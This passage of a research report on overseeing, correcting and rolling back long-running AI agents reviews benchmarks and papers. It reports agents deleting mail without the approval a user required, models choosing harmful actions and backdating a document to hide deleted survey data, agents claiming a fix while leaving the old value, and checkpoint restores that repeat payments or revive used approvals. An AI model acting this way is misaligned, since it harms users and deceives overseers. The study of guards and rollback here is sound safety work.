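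These studies test only part of an overseer's job. The second and third used questions with finished answers, so nothing was pending. None of the displays lists what is still due to happen, which someone opening the billing run at 05:30 most needs to know.

### When a correction takes time to work

An overseer who sends a correction may have to wait to see whether it has worked. People handle such delays badly. The classic demonstration is John Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), which used a board game about supplying beer. Four players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they fill orders from their stock and order more from the next player up the chain, and deliveries typically take about four weeks. A spare case costs $0.50 a week and an unfilled order costs $1. Customer demand rises from four cases a week to eight and stays there.

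The teams' costs averaged about $2,000, roughly ten times what a good ordering rule would have achieved. Players ran short, ordered more, saw nothing arrive and ordered more again. Weeks later the deliveries all came in and left them with far too much beer. Sterman found that a simple rule described most players' orders well:

order = expected demand + α(*T* − *S* − β*L*)

Here *T* is the player's target, *S* is the stock in hand, and *L* is everything the player has ordered that has not yet arrived. The share of the gap that the player tries to close each week is α, and β is how fully the player counts earlier orders, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (in full). The average β was about 0.34, so players behaved as though they had forgotten two-thirds of what was on its way, even though they had written down their own orders. Many blamed the swings on the customers.

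An overseer can make the same mistake. Suppose someone notices the wrong price at 22:35 and tells the billing agent to reduce it by $10. The agent is waiting for a slow tool, so the table still shows $49 a minute later, and the person sends the message again. The agent then carries out both requests and sets the price to $29. An instruction to set the price to $39 would have been safe to repeat. The risk is greater with several people on call, because each may not know what the others have already requested.

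The size of Sterman's effect does not carry over to agents. His players had to make the same numerical decision every week, whereas an overseer may make one correction and can often ask the agent whether it has received that correction. But the players went wrong even though they could have worked out *L* from their own notes, so a screen that only lists corrections in progress may not be enough. Showing what will still be wrong once those corrections have taken effect would probably help more.

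### How agents take a change of instruction

An agent that receives a correction has to fit it into work already under way. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of five kinds of website, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. For each task, an AI model rewrote the original instruction in three ways, and the researchers checked the results. One version lacked a detail that a later message added, another contained a mistake that a later message corrected, and the third had an extra condition that a later message withdrew. Each rewritten instruction and its later message together meant the same as the original, so the right answer was known.

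The researchers first let the agent work from the incomplete or faulty instruction and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60% of those actions, inserted the message and let the agent continue. The table shows how often each model then did what the user finally wanted, calculated from Zou and colleagues' counts.

| Model | Detail added | Mistake corrected | Condition withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
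| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |

The messages made a difference. Without them, Opus would have met the user's final wishes in 13% of the first group, 2% of the second and 30% of the third. The last figure is higher because an agent that follows an unnecessary condition can still reach the right answer.

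Zou and colleagues also found that success rose steeply over about the first ten actions after the interruption and then leveled off. When the interruption added a detail to the task, Opus had succeeded in about half the tasks after ten actions and gained only another five percentage points by the thirtieth. On tasks like these, an agent that hasn't adapted soon after a correction probably won't, so someone who has just sent one should stay and watch. When a model failed both with and without the message, it usually wrote more after the interruption before failing.

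In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the journey should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The agent in the failed run could acknowledge the message and still leave the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong journey. The successful agent changed the field and had the map recalculate the route. A billing agent might likewise reply that the price is $39 but leave $49 in the table, so the overseer should check the table.

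It's hard to tell how much of the failure is due to the interruption, because InterruptBench compares interrupted runs with runs that never receive the message, not with runs in which the agent has the complete instruction from the start. If Opus would have completed only 60% of the tasks with the complete instruction, then the interruption lowered its success rate very little, but if it would have completed 90%, the drop was large.

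A related problem affects the version with three successive messages, where Opus's success rate rose from 21% after one message to 36% after two and 42% after all three. Each message supplied something the agent needed, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. DeepSeek's result is more informative, because its success rate fell slightly from the second message to the third even though it had more information. The paper also varies when the interruption happens, but several rows of those results are identical for different models. This suggests a copying error, so the results are a poor basis for advice about timing.

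The six models all date from 2025, and today's best models would probably score higher. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes GPT-5.3-Codex as easier to redirect partway through a run without losing its progress, though OpenAI is describing its own product.

InterruptBench's interruptions never invalidate work the agent has already done, which is the benchmark's main limitation for this subject. They resemble a message sent to the billing agent at 22:40, when correcting the price table is enough. By 23:00, correcting the table alone would leave 250 accounts wrong. An agent could score 100% on InterruptBench without ever having to undo a completed change, which requires the rollback methods described in the next section.

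### Rules forgotten on resuming

A conversation in the middle of a task also adds text between the agent's original rules and its later actions. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents still follow those rules when they return to the task. In its example, a user asks an agent to tidy an inbox but to get approval before deleting any e-mail, and the agent complies at first. After a long stretch of unrelated conversation, the user asks it to carry on with the inbox, and it starts deleting without asking, even though nobody has withdrawn the rule or attacked the system.

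Their benchmark, SCARBench, has 103 such scenarios, involving e-mail, files, finance, calendars and devices, network requests, and running scripts. Each has four versions, making 412 cases, because the conversation before the task resumes can be short or long and the user may or may not repeat the rule on resuming. Software checks the agent's actions as well as the final state, so an agent that breaks the rule and then tidies up still fails.

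GPT-5.5 broke the rule while completing the task in 1.0% of cases in three of the four versions. It did so in 12.4% of cases in the fourth, which had a long conversation and no reminder. In that version, the other four large models broke the rule in 9–10% of cases, and a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, broke it in 31%.

The four versions make it possible to separate the effect of length from the effect of leaving the rule unsaid. After a short conversation, GPT-5.5 completed the task safely 89.3% of the time with a reminder and 90.3% without, so the reminder made no real difference. After a long one, the figures were 88.7% and 76.3%. The effect of the longer conversation is therefore

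(76.3 − 88.7) − (90.3 − 89.3) = −13.4 percentage points.

All seven models tested showed a drop of this kind. The "long" conversations were only about 6,000 tokens, perhaps a dozen pages, and the rule was still in the text. An agent that has worked for hours has much more to read, and its harness may have shortened the older parts to save space, possibly losing the rule. OpenAI's long-running model had the same weakness before retraining.

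Shen and colleagues calculate how risk accumulates when an agent has repeated opportunities to break a rule. They assume that at each opportunity, an agent that has kept the rule so far has at least a probability ε of breaking it. The formula for irreversible calls, with ε in place of 0.008, then gives a lower limit on the chance of at least one breach. If ε is 1%, that chance is at least 63% over 100 opportunities. The opportunities don't have to be independent, but the risk must be at least ε each time. SCARBench results can't show that this condition holds, because an agent might fail repeatedly in a few scenarios and never in the others.

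Shen and colleagues' remedy, STAR-Guard, stores each rule when the user first gives it, along with the situations it applies to. When a related task comes up, the system adds the rule to the new request, and a separate program checks each proposed action before it takes effect. With STAR-Guard, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in the fourth version and completed 94.0% of the tasks safely, up from 76.3%. On Qwen3.5-4B, repeating the rule alone cut breaches from 31% to 4%, most of the total improvement, while a general reminder left them at 28%. The same team designed both the benchmark and the defence, so the results may be too favourable. Even so, whoever tells an agent to carry on should repeat the specific rules that still apply, which requires no new software.

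### Carrying on as before

The wording of that message also matters because an agent that resumes reads a record of its own earlier actions, and some of those may be the ones that made the person step in. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 short scenarios in which three harmful steps had already happened, and the model had to choose from two safe actions and two harmful ones. In one scenario, a student has been discarding inconvenient survey responses and hiding it, and the student's adviser now asks for the raw data.

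With a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 chose a safe action every time. When Rodríguez Salgado added one sentence telling the model to stay consistent with the strategy in its earlier actions, the same four models chose a harmful action in 91–98% of scenarios. In the survey case, nine of the 17 models went further than continuing and chose to backdate a document to make the deletions look planned.

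The sentence had little effect by itself. When the three earlier steps were all safe, no model chose a harmful action more than 8% of the time. Models differed in how many bad steps it took to change their behavior. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate of harmful choices rose from 4% to 100% after one bad step, while GPT-5.5's stayed at 3% or below after one and reached 76% after two. The abstract, however, puts GPT-5.5's threshold at three. Smaller models were often less affected, perhaps because they are less inclined to pick up a pattern from examples. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a harmful action in 14% of scenarios and GPT-5.4 nano in 7%.

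For some models, the bad history alone seemed to be enough to lead to harmful choices. Under the neutral instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose a harmful action in 76% of scenarios and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 48%. The order of the options accounted for part of Gemini's rate, which fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado rearranged them.

The models made single choices in hypothetical scenarios written by one person, with their step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible. A model that can reason first, or that sees the results of its actions, might behave differently. The added sentence is also an order, and obeying a bad order is a different failing from drifting into bad habits.

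Even so, overseers may give that order without meaning to. An overseer could naturally write "Fix the price and then carry on exactly as before" to the billing agent at 23:00, but what the agent did before includes 250 updates at $49. It would be safer to say which steps were wrong and what the agent should do instead. Rodríguez Salgado tested no countermeasures, so it is not yet known how well such a message would work.

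## How is half-finished work rolled back?

By 05:30 on Tuesday, the billing agent's mistake has spread to the accounts, the queued e-mails and the pending charges. Someone has to decide what to reverse first and how to handle changes that nobody can reverse exactly. Database researchers worked on this problem decades before AI agents existed.

### Sagas

A database normally treats a job as one transaction and locks the data involved until the job is finished, so nobody else can use half-finished work. If the job takes hours, everybody else has to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting such a job into short transactions, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, each of which takes effect as soon as it finishes. Each step comes with a compensating step, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on, which cancels its effect. They called the whole series a saga. The database guarantees one of two outcomes. Either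 every step succeeds,

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ,

or the job stops after some step *j* and the database compensates for the finished steps in reverse order:

*T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁.

The billing run would make a saga of four steps, since reading and copying the records need no compensation. (Strictly, each update, e-mail and charge would be a step of its own.)

| Step | Compensating step | Time to compensate for all of it |
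|---|---|---|
| *T*₁: write the price table | *C*₁: delete the table | Seconds |
| *T*₂: update the accounts | *C*₂: restore them from the saved copy | 2 hours |
| *T*₃: queue the e-mails | *C*₃: clear the queue | 5 minutes |
| *T*₄: charge the cards | *C*₄: cancel the payments | 1 hour 40 minutes |

Suppose the price had been right, but the payment system failed at 02:05 after 800 charges and the company decided to call off the change. Cancelling the 800 payments takes 40 minutes, clearing the queue takes five, and restoring the accounts takes two hours. The rollback is finished by 04:50, more than an hour before the e-mails were due to go out.

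Undoing the steps in strict reverse order works badly if someone discovers the wrong price at 05:30. Cancelling all 2,000 payments would take until 07:10, but the queued e-mails would go out at 06:00. Reverse order is needed where one step builds on another's result, but the charges don't depend on the e-mails. An overseer can therefore clear the e-mail queue first, or clear it while cancelling the payments.

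A saga can also go forward after a failure. If the company still wanted the change after the 02:05 failure, it could charge the remaining 1,200 cards. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of a bank calculating interest on every account, a job that it may always be possible to finish. They also let a program mark save-points between steps. After a failure, the database compensates only back to the last save-point, then reruns the steps that follow it.

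All this works only if the compensating programs exist before anything goes wrong and survive a crash. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest storing them in the database before the rest of the saga starts. An agent that works out how to undo a change only after the change has failed lacks this protection. If the company had tested *C*₂ on one account at 22:45, it would have discovered then that the saved copy lacked the discounts.

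### What compensation leaves behind

Compensation does not always return the data to their earlier state, and often it shouldn't. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, a program reserves a seat on a flight and later has to cancel the reservation. Restoring the old number of reservations could erase bookings that other customers made in the meantime, so the program has to subtract one from the current number.

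The billing company has the same choice when it corrects an account. Suppose a customer adds a $5 option at 03:00, bringing the account to $54. Setting the price to $39 would remove the option, while subtracting $10 gives the correct price of $44. But subtracting is unsafe to repeat, as the duplicated correction in the previous section showed, so the company also needs a record of which accounts it has already corrected.

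Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, examined what should happen to work that others have based on the cancelled step. One option is to cancel that work too, then whatever depended on it, and so on with no obvious limit. Compensation instead leaves other people's work in place, but the final state may differ from the one that would have existed without the mistake. In their example, a customer returns goods to a shop after the sale has already led the shop to order more stock and add the customer to a mailing list. The shop must decide as a matter of policy whether to cancel the order and whether to keep the customer on the list, because no general rule can settle either question. The billing company would face similar decisions about a partner whose software copied the $49 price at 23:30.

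Customers can also see a saga's partial results. Anyone who logs in at 01:30 finds the wrong price, and restoring the account later does not change what they saw. The right compensating step can change over time. Clearing the queue does not help once the e-mails have gone out, so a single *C*₃ written in advance would not be enough.

Compensation can fail, for example if the payment company rejects a cancellation. Korth and colleagues hold that a compensating transaction must finish once it has begun, because aborting it makes no sense. In practice this means retrying until it works or handing the case to a person.

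A saga also needs something to start the compensation. In the billing run no step failed, because the database accepted $49 just as it would have accepted $39. Korth and colleagues describe such transactions as "committed erroneously", meaning that the system detected no problem and the reason for undoing them was discovered only later. Their method covers these cases once somebody notices the error.

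### Sagas for teams of agents

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the idea to several agents working together. It pairs each operation with a compensating one. It also records, outside the agents' own memory, the data they work on, what they have done and why, and which operations depend on which. When something fails, the system uses these dependencies to determine which operations to compensate for.

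Chang and Geng's design example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne and back, with a budget of $5,000 and five bookings: a flight, a hotel, a train, another hotel and the flight home. If the second hotel has no rooms left, SagaLLM can cancel the affected bookings and replan that part of the trip. They write that compensating actions return a failed job to its original state, but they also mention cancellation fees, which would leave the traveller with less money than at the start.

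Separate checking agents validate each step. Chang and Geng keep the text these agents read very short so they do not lose track of earlier constraints. In one of their tests, Claude 3.7 lost track of such constraints when it revised a family's plan for a six o'clock Thanksgiving dinner after the father's flight was delayed by three hours. The revised plan left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for an hour's drive, cut the time for side dishes from two hours to 90 minutes and moved dinner to 6:30, although the instructions ruled out all four changes.

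Chang and Geng report that SagaLLM kept to such constraints better than models working alone. However, they tested it on four planning problems with models from early 2025, and cancelling an entry in a plan has no consequences outside the plan. The results are therefore better evidence about checking and record-keeping than about compensating for real bookings.

### Restoring the agent and restoring the world

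Zhai and colleagues distinguish the agent's context, which is the text the model reads, from the state of the world. Anyone who controls the harness can return the context to an earlier point by deleting everything after it. The state of the world includes files, accounts and queues, and only some of it can be restored.

Restoring an agent's files without its context, or its context without its files, can do harm. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves both together each time the model makes a decision. The agent has one tool to list earlier checkpoints and another to return to one of them with a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files in the agent's workspace, cuts the context back to the same moment and inserts the note. It takes the results of earlier steps from a log instead of running them again, so a message sent before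 the checkpoint does not go out twice.

They tested it on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks. Each task has a hidden list of 5 to 12 requirements, and whenever the agent submits its work, a program reports the first unmet requirement back to it. A run fails if the same requirement comes up five times in a row. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 met every requirement when the researchers switched off parts of the system.

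| What returns to the checkpoint | Note about the failed attempt? | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the agent carries on | No | 62.2% |
| Context only | Yes | 43.9% |
| Files only | Yes | 65.9% |
| Context and files | No | 51.2% |
| Context and files | Yes | 87.8% |

Restoring only the context was much worse than not going back. The agent then remembered the files as they had been earlier, but the files still contained the results of the failed attempt. An overseer who resets the billing agent to 22:29 but leaves the accounts as they are creates the same mismatch. Going back without a note was also worse than carrying on, probably because the agent repeated the mistake.

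Restarting each task from the beginning, with notes from the failed attempts, gave 78.0%. One task, attempted by the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, shows why restarting can work less well than returning to a later point. The agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and then catalogue some files, including six deliberately broken ones that it had to leave unchanged. With the wrong setting, the cataloguing program overwrote the broken files with valid ones. The agent that carried on from there made new broken files, but they did not match the originals. The agent that restarted lost its repairs each time and had not succeeded after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before it ran the cataloguing program, kept its repairs and used the right setting.

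The advantage was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers designed. AgentRewind completed 83.1% of tasks there, compared with 78.7% for carrying on and 70.8% for restarting. Both benchmarks also include a program that alerts the agent when its work has failed. An overseer can't count on having such a program, and the billing agent had none to detect the wrong price.

Zhuang and colleagues say that AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace and cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. It also does not restore some workspace files, such as those holding passwords. In the billing run, it could restore little more than the agent's notes and saved copy of the customers' terms.

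### What the agent should remember

A restored agent may repeat its mistake. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Something had flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state.

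Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, therefore treat rollback as three decisions: when to go back, how far, and what to keep. Their system, RIR, reviews the run at intervals or when the agent asks for a rollback. The agent's request does not restore anything by itself, because a reviewer (the same model with different instructions) decides whether to go back. If the reviewer lets the run continue, it gives an urgency score *u* between 0 and 1, which sets the number of steps until the next review:

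*L* = *L*(min) + (1 − *u*)(*L*(max) − *L*(min)).

With the default limits of four and eight steps, an urgency of 0.25 means a review after seven steps, and an urgency of 1 means one after four.

To decide how far to roll back, the model first identifies the part of the run that probably contains the cause of the problem. It then chooses the latest checkpoint in that part where the cause is absent, to keep as much sound work as possible.

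RIR keeps four kinds of information after a rollback: the goal, general facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and an explanation of the last failure. It deliberately leaves out claims about the current state. For example, if a billing agent returned to a checkpoint from before it updated the accounts, "the instruction says $39" would still be true, but "all accounts are up to date" would not.

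Yu and colleagues tested RIR on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require web searches and other tools. With DeepSeek-V3, its average success rate across the three was 69.4%. The best alternative, an ordinary agent with no recovery method, averaged 62.9%. With two other models, RIR beat the best alternative by about three percentage points.

On the science experiments, the ordinary agent with DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 67.9% of the time. Adding rollback alone raised this to 69.4%, adding retained lessons alone raised it to 70.5%, and adding both raised it to 76.8%. Rolling back more often did not in itself help. An older method rolled back about 2.9 times per task, compared with about 0.9 for RIR, but succeeded only 53.5% of the time.

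Yu and colleagues prove that the best possible policy with a free choice of how far to go back does at least as well as the best policy limited to, say, full restarts. Adding an option never makes the best possible policy worse, and they acknowledge that their proof does not guarantee better results in practice.

Leaving out the current state makes sense in a simulation, where a rollback restores everything. If some effects survive the rollback, the agent also needs to know about them. For example, a billing agent rolled back to 01:55 needs to know that the 2,000 charges it made at 02:00 still exist, or it will probably make them again.

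### The earliest-conflict rule

Zhai and colleagues propose a rule for choosing the return point when a user changes the instruction during a run. It uses their classes of reversible, compensable and irreversible actions, and works in four stages:

1. Go through the agent's actions in order and find the first compensable or irreversible one that contradicts the new instruction. A language model makes this judgement.
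2. Set the return point just before that action.
3. Undo everything after the return point, by reversing the reversible actions and compensating for the compensable ones. Irreversible actions need special handling.
4. Cut the agent's context back to the return point and plan the rest of the task again.

Suppose the billing price had been right, but at 01:05 the manager wanted different wording in the e-mails the agent had queued at 01:00. If the queued e-mails count as compensable, the rule is to go back to the point just before the agent queued them. Clearing the queue takes five minutes, and then the agent can write new e-mails. In a full restart, the agent would also have to restore the accounts, which would take until 03:10, and then repeat two hours and 45 minutes of reading and updating. It could not start on the new e-mails until 05:55, five minutes before they were due to go out.

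Zhai and colleagues give a proof that the rule is optimal. They assume that the cost of compensation and the amount of wasted work never fall as the agent goes further back. The best return point is then the latest one at which all the work kept is compatible with the new instruction. This is correct, but they also claim in the proof that going further back always costs strictly more, which does not follow because their assumption allows equal costs.

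A more serious limitation is that the proof compares only rollbacks that undo everything after a single earlier point. If the manager asks for the new wording at 02:15, the agent has already charged the cards. The charges are correct, but they came after the e-mails, so under the rule the agent must cancel all 2,000. That takes an hour and 40 minutes, and the agent then has to charge the cards again. Replacing only the e-mails would take five minutes plus the time to write new ones, but the proof doesn't cover this option because it keeps a later action while undoing an earlier one.

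The proof also leaves out the effort needed to finish the remaining work. An agent that keeps a lot of its old context may need longer to finish than one that starts afresh.

A different weakness is that the scan skips reversible actions. If someone corrects the price to $39 at 23:00, the agent has written the table and updated 250 accounts, and all of these changes are reversible. The scan finds no conflict, so the rule undoes nothing. If the correction came at 02:15, the scan would stop at the e-mails, and the rule would clear the queue and cancel the charges but leave $49 in the table and in all 2,000 accounts. The agent might notice the old price when it plans again, but the rule does not require it to check. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that only compensable and irreversible actions can conflict with a new instruction. Zhai and colleagues call this assumption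 a reasonable approximation, but in the billing run it fails for the action that caused the damage.

A better rule would check every action that changes the world, then undo the conflicting ones and any later actions that used their results. In the wrong-price example, that means undoing the table, the accounts, the e-mails and the charges, but in the wording example, only the e-mails. This requires a record of which action used which result, like those SagaLLM and Cordon keep. If the record misses a link, faulty work stays in place. When records are poor, it may therefore be safer to use the cruder method of returning to a single point before the mistake, which removes everything after it that can be undone.

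### Fewer wasted steps, but not much less work

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on the same simulated tasks they used for their reversibility ratio, in 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3. They counted an action as wasted if the agent took it before the new instruction and later discarded it. The AI judge again scored quality from 1 to 5.

| Response to the new instruction | Quality | Wasted steps | Total steps | Tokens |
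|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest-conflict rule | 3.07 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 136,800 |
| Full restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 30.2 | 116,600 |
| Add the instruction and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 28.2 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the instruction | 1.99 | 0 | 22.9 | 110,000 |

A full restart wasted 14.6 times as many steps as the rule, for similar quality. The test almost guaranteed a large difference, because the new instruction always came right after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it. The rule never had to discard more than that one step, while a restart also discarded all the preparation. When the instruction came after the last such action, as in some of the scripted runs described earlier, the rule wasted 2.1 steps and a restart wasted 7.7, less than four times as many.

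The rule also saved much less total work than the ratio suggests. It cut wasted steps by 10.6 per run but total steps by only 2.6, and it used 17% more tokens, including those for conflict checks. Avoiding wasted steps is still valuable where each one involves a real cancellation fee or an apology to a customer, but the tests used simulated tools and could not measure that benefit.

The results were less encouraging with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The rule scored 2.07 for quality, about the same as ignoring the new instruction (2.08) and lower than a full restart (2.48). Zhai and colleagues conclude that the method needs an agent that can plan well after a partial rollback.

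### Paying twice

Restoring an agent after a crash can erase its only memory of something that happened. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob, using a new reference number, and then asks a service Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service sends back a faulty reply that crashes the agent, and the harness restores the checkpoint from just before the transfer. The agent makes the transfer again with a different reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

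In a test with a simulated bank, Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B paid twice in all ten trials that included a restore from a checkpoint, and in none of the ten trials without one. The researchers placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the trials show how the fault works but not how common it is. However, users and developers have reported related faults, including repeated charges and duplicate e-mails, in all 12 agent frameworks surveyed.

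A crash in the billing run could have the same result. If the agent failed after 800 charges and restarted from a checkpoint at 02:00, it might charge all 2,000 cards. The first 800 customers would pay $49 twice, an extra $39,200. As a precaution, ordinary software can create the reference from the account number and billing period, so that a repeated charge carries the same reference. If the company later cancels the $49 charge and charges $39 instead, the new charge needs a new reference, which the software should issue only after the cancellation has gone through.

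Restoring a checkpoint can also revive a permission that the agent has already used. In another of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a manager gives an agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the agent deletes the data, a dishonest employee restores the agent to the moment just after the manager gave the approval. The agent again holds an approval that looks unused, and the employee tells it to delete a different customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine. When the server also kept a list of used approvals, it rejected the request. Outside the laboratory, a user of Vault, a program for storing passwords and keys, reported a similar fault in which a single-use token reappeared after a restore.

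Zheng and colleagues propose recording every irreversible call outside the agent. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the record. If the two mean the same thing, the agent would receive the old result instead of repeating the action. If they differ, for example in the recipient, the system would block the call until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work. It would also warn an agent about to reuse an old approval. The researchers did not build this system, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or be deceived. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) specifies, in a form that a computer can check, what a framework should guarantee when it saves and resumes a run. It also measures five frameworks against this standard and supplies a repair.

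A restore can also destroy work by other people or agents. For example, a customer's new address can disappear if the company restores the whole account. Zheng and colleagues cite a complaint from a user of the coding tool Cursor that undoing one agent's changes also reverted those of unrelated agents.

### How many systems offer any rollback?

Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and found in June 2026 that only 27, about 6%, offered any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. They covered mainly research papers and do not claim the survey is complete, so the share among commercial products could be quite different. The survey also predates AgentRewind and RIR.

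The 27 include three kinds of rollback: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a partly finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues think the number is almost certainly too high for the last kind, which the billing company would need at 05:30. They also say current benchmarks give agents little reason to prepare for it. In the benchmarks they reviewed, a payment counts as correct if it fits the task, even if the agent hasn't kept the information needed to trace and reverse it.

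## How can an action be judged before its effects are visible?

A company rolls work back only after somebody has judged it wrong. In the billing run, the overseer has to make that judgement before 06:00 to stop the e-mails. The overseer can use the record of the run, the current state of the company's systems and perhaps a forecast, but cannot yet see the outcome.

### Reasonable at the time, or good in the end

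An overseer can judge an action by whether it was reasonable given what could be known when the agent took it, or by how it turned out, and these judgments often differ.

Suppose the agent had entered $39 as instructed, but a competitor halved its price at 04:00 and 300 customers left by Friday. The result would be bad even though the agent did nothing wrong. Now suppose it had entered $49, but the mail server and the payment system both happened to be down that night, and a clerk noticed the price in the morning. Nobody would be harmed, but the agent would have made the same mistake as in the original example and might well make it again.

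Outcomes are an especially poor guide to precautions. Before overwriting any accounts, the agent could test the saved copy by restoring one account, for perhaps $5. If there is a 2% chance that the copy lacks the discounts, and the company would then lose $20 on each of 2,000 accounts, skipping the test costs 0.02 × $40,000 = $800 on average. Yet on 98 nights out of 100, skipping the test saves $5. A company that judged the agent only by results would wait an average of 50 runs to see the first loss.

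Judging only whether an action was reasonable can also mislead reviewers. If the manual for the company's export tool incorrectly lists discounts among the data the tool saves, an agent that trusts the manual acts reasonably, and so will the next one. Reviewers learn that the manual needs correcting only when they see that discounts were lost. They can also mistake a familiar procedure for a sound one, as the participants did in studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

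The judgment also depends on whose knowledge is used to make it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper about training methods, gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In its match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a move that looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. A human supervisor who vetoed moves that seemed unreasonable would have vetoed that one. In Go, the final score settles the question, but when an agent does something strange in a company's systems, the overseer may be unable to tell whether it has found a better method or a flaw in how the company scores its work.

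An overseer who has to decide at 02:15 can only use the first standard. Outcomes can be used later to check whether such judgements were good.

### Scoring the process

*LPS-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the first standard to agents that operate computers. It has 570 cases with simulated tools. An AI judge reads the complete record of each run and fails it if any step breaks the safety rules for that case, even if everything ends well. In one case, a user asks the agent to book a row of seats for "the product leads" with the card "we used last time". The agent doesn't know who the product leads are, and it finds several saved cards. It fails if it guesses, even if it guesses correctly.

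Five of the nine types of risk involve an attacker. The other four can arise with an honest user: doing subtasks in a dangerous order, following instructions too literally, guessing missing details and wasting resources. On average, the 13 models tested were safe in 32% of the attack cases and 29% of the others. They did worst when details were missing, with only 7% of runs safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe in 96% of the attack cases but only 6% of the cases with missing details.

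The AI judge seems reliable, since it matched the human verdict in 202 of the 210 runs on which two human reviewers agreed. The scores for individual models are less certain. When the researchers reran ten of the missing-detail cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe in 60% of them. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's best models may do considerably better.

### Forecasting the rest of the run

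A guard is a program, often a language model, that checks an agent's steps and can block them. Most guards judge what the agent has done so far and what it is about to do. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a guard that predicts how the run will continue before judging it. In the paper's example, an agent has set up graphics software that needs a particular version of a driver. For a later task, the agent plans to install a newer driver, which looks routine but would break the earlier work. A guard can detect the problem only by connecting the two tasks.

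To get training data, Xiong and colleagues had AI models invent tasks, play the agent and simulate the tools' replies. They cut each run at important decisions. GPT-5.5 then summarised what happened after each cut and labelled the part before it as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe. This gave 75,180 examples, of which 34,100 were safe, 18,665 unsafe and 22,415 potentially unsafe.

The guard, called VANGUARD, is a small model, Qwen3-8B, that learns two tasks. It writes a forecast from the partial run, then judges safety from the partial run and the forecast together. During training it writes eight forecasts for each example and makes eight judgements from each forecast. A judgement earns 90% of its reward for the right label and 10% for the right format. The reward for a forecast is

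*r* = ½ × similarity + ½ × usefulness,

where similarity measures how well the forecast matches what really happened next, and usefulness is the average reward of the eight judgements based on it. Suppose a forecast has a similarity of 0.6, and six of its eight judgements have the right label and all eight the right format. Its usefulness is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.775, and its reward is about 0.69. This coupling teaches the model to forecast the details that matter for safety, such as the recipient of a message.

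Xiong and colleagues tested the guard on four benchmarks with an agent based on Qwen3-32B. The table shows the share of runs in which an attack succeeded or the agent otherwise did something unsafe.

| Benchmark | No guard | Average of six other guards | Qwen3-8B without the training | VANGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.166 | 0.089 | 0.066 | 0.054 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 0.293 | 0.165 | 0.128 | 0.068 |
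| AgentLAB | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.123 | 0.088 |
| LPS-Bench | 0.842 | 0.485 | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Mean | 0.397 | 0.230 | 0.160 | 0.071 |

Qwen3-8B, the model VANGUARD started from, is the best of the six other guards and a fairer comparison than their average, which includes some weak ones. Most of VANGUARD's improvement over Qwen3-8B comes from LPS-Bench. On the other three benchmarks, the mean falls only from 0.106 to 0.070. The training may also have suited LPS-Bench especially well, because Xiong and colleagues' list of mistakes that agents make by themselves includes the same four types that LPS-Bench tests.

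A guard could score zero by halting every run immediately, so the amount of harmless work it lets through also matters. Xiong and colleagues measured this only on AgentDojo, where the agent completed 68% of 97 harmless tasks with VANGUARD, the same as with no guard, and an average of 63% with the other guards.

### How much the forecast contributes

Xiong and colleagues also tested altered versions of the guard on three of the benchmarks.

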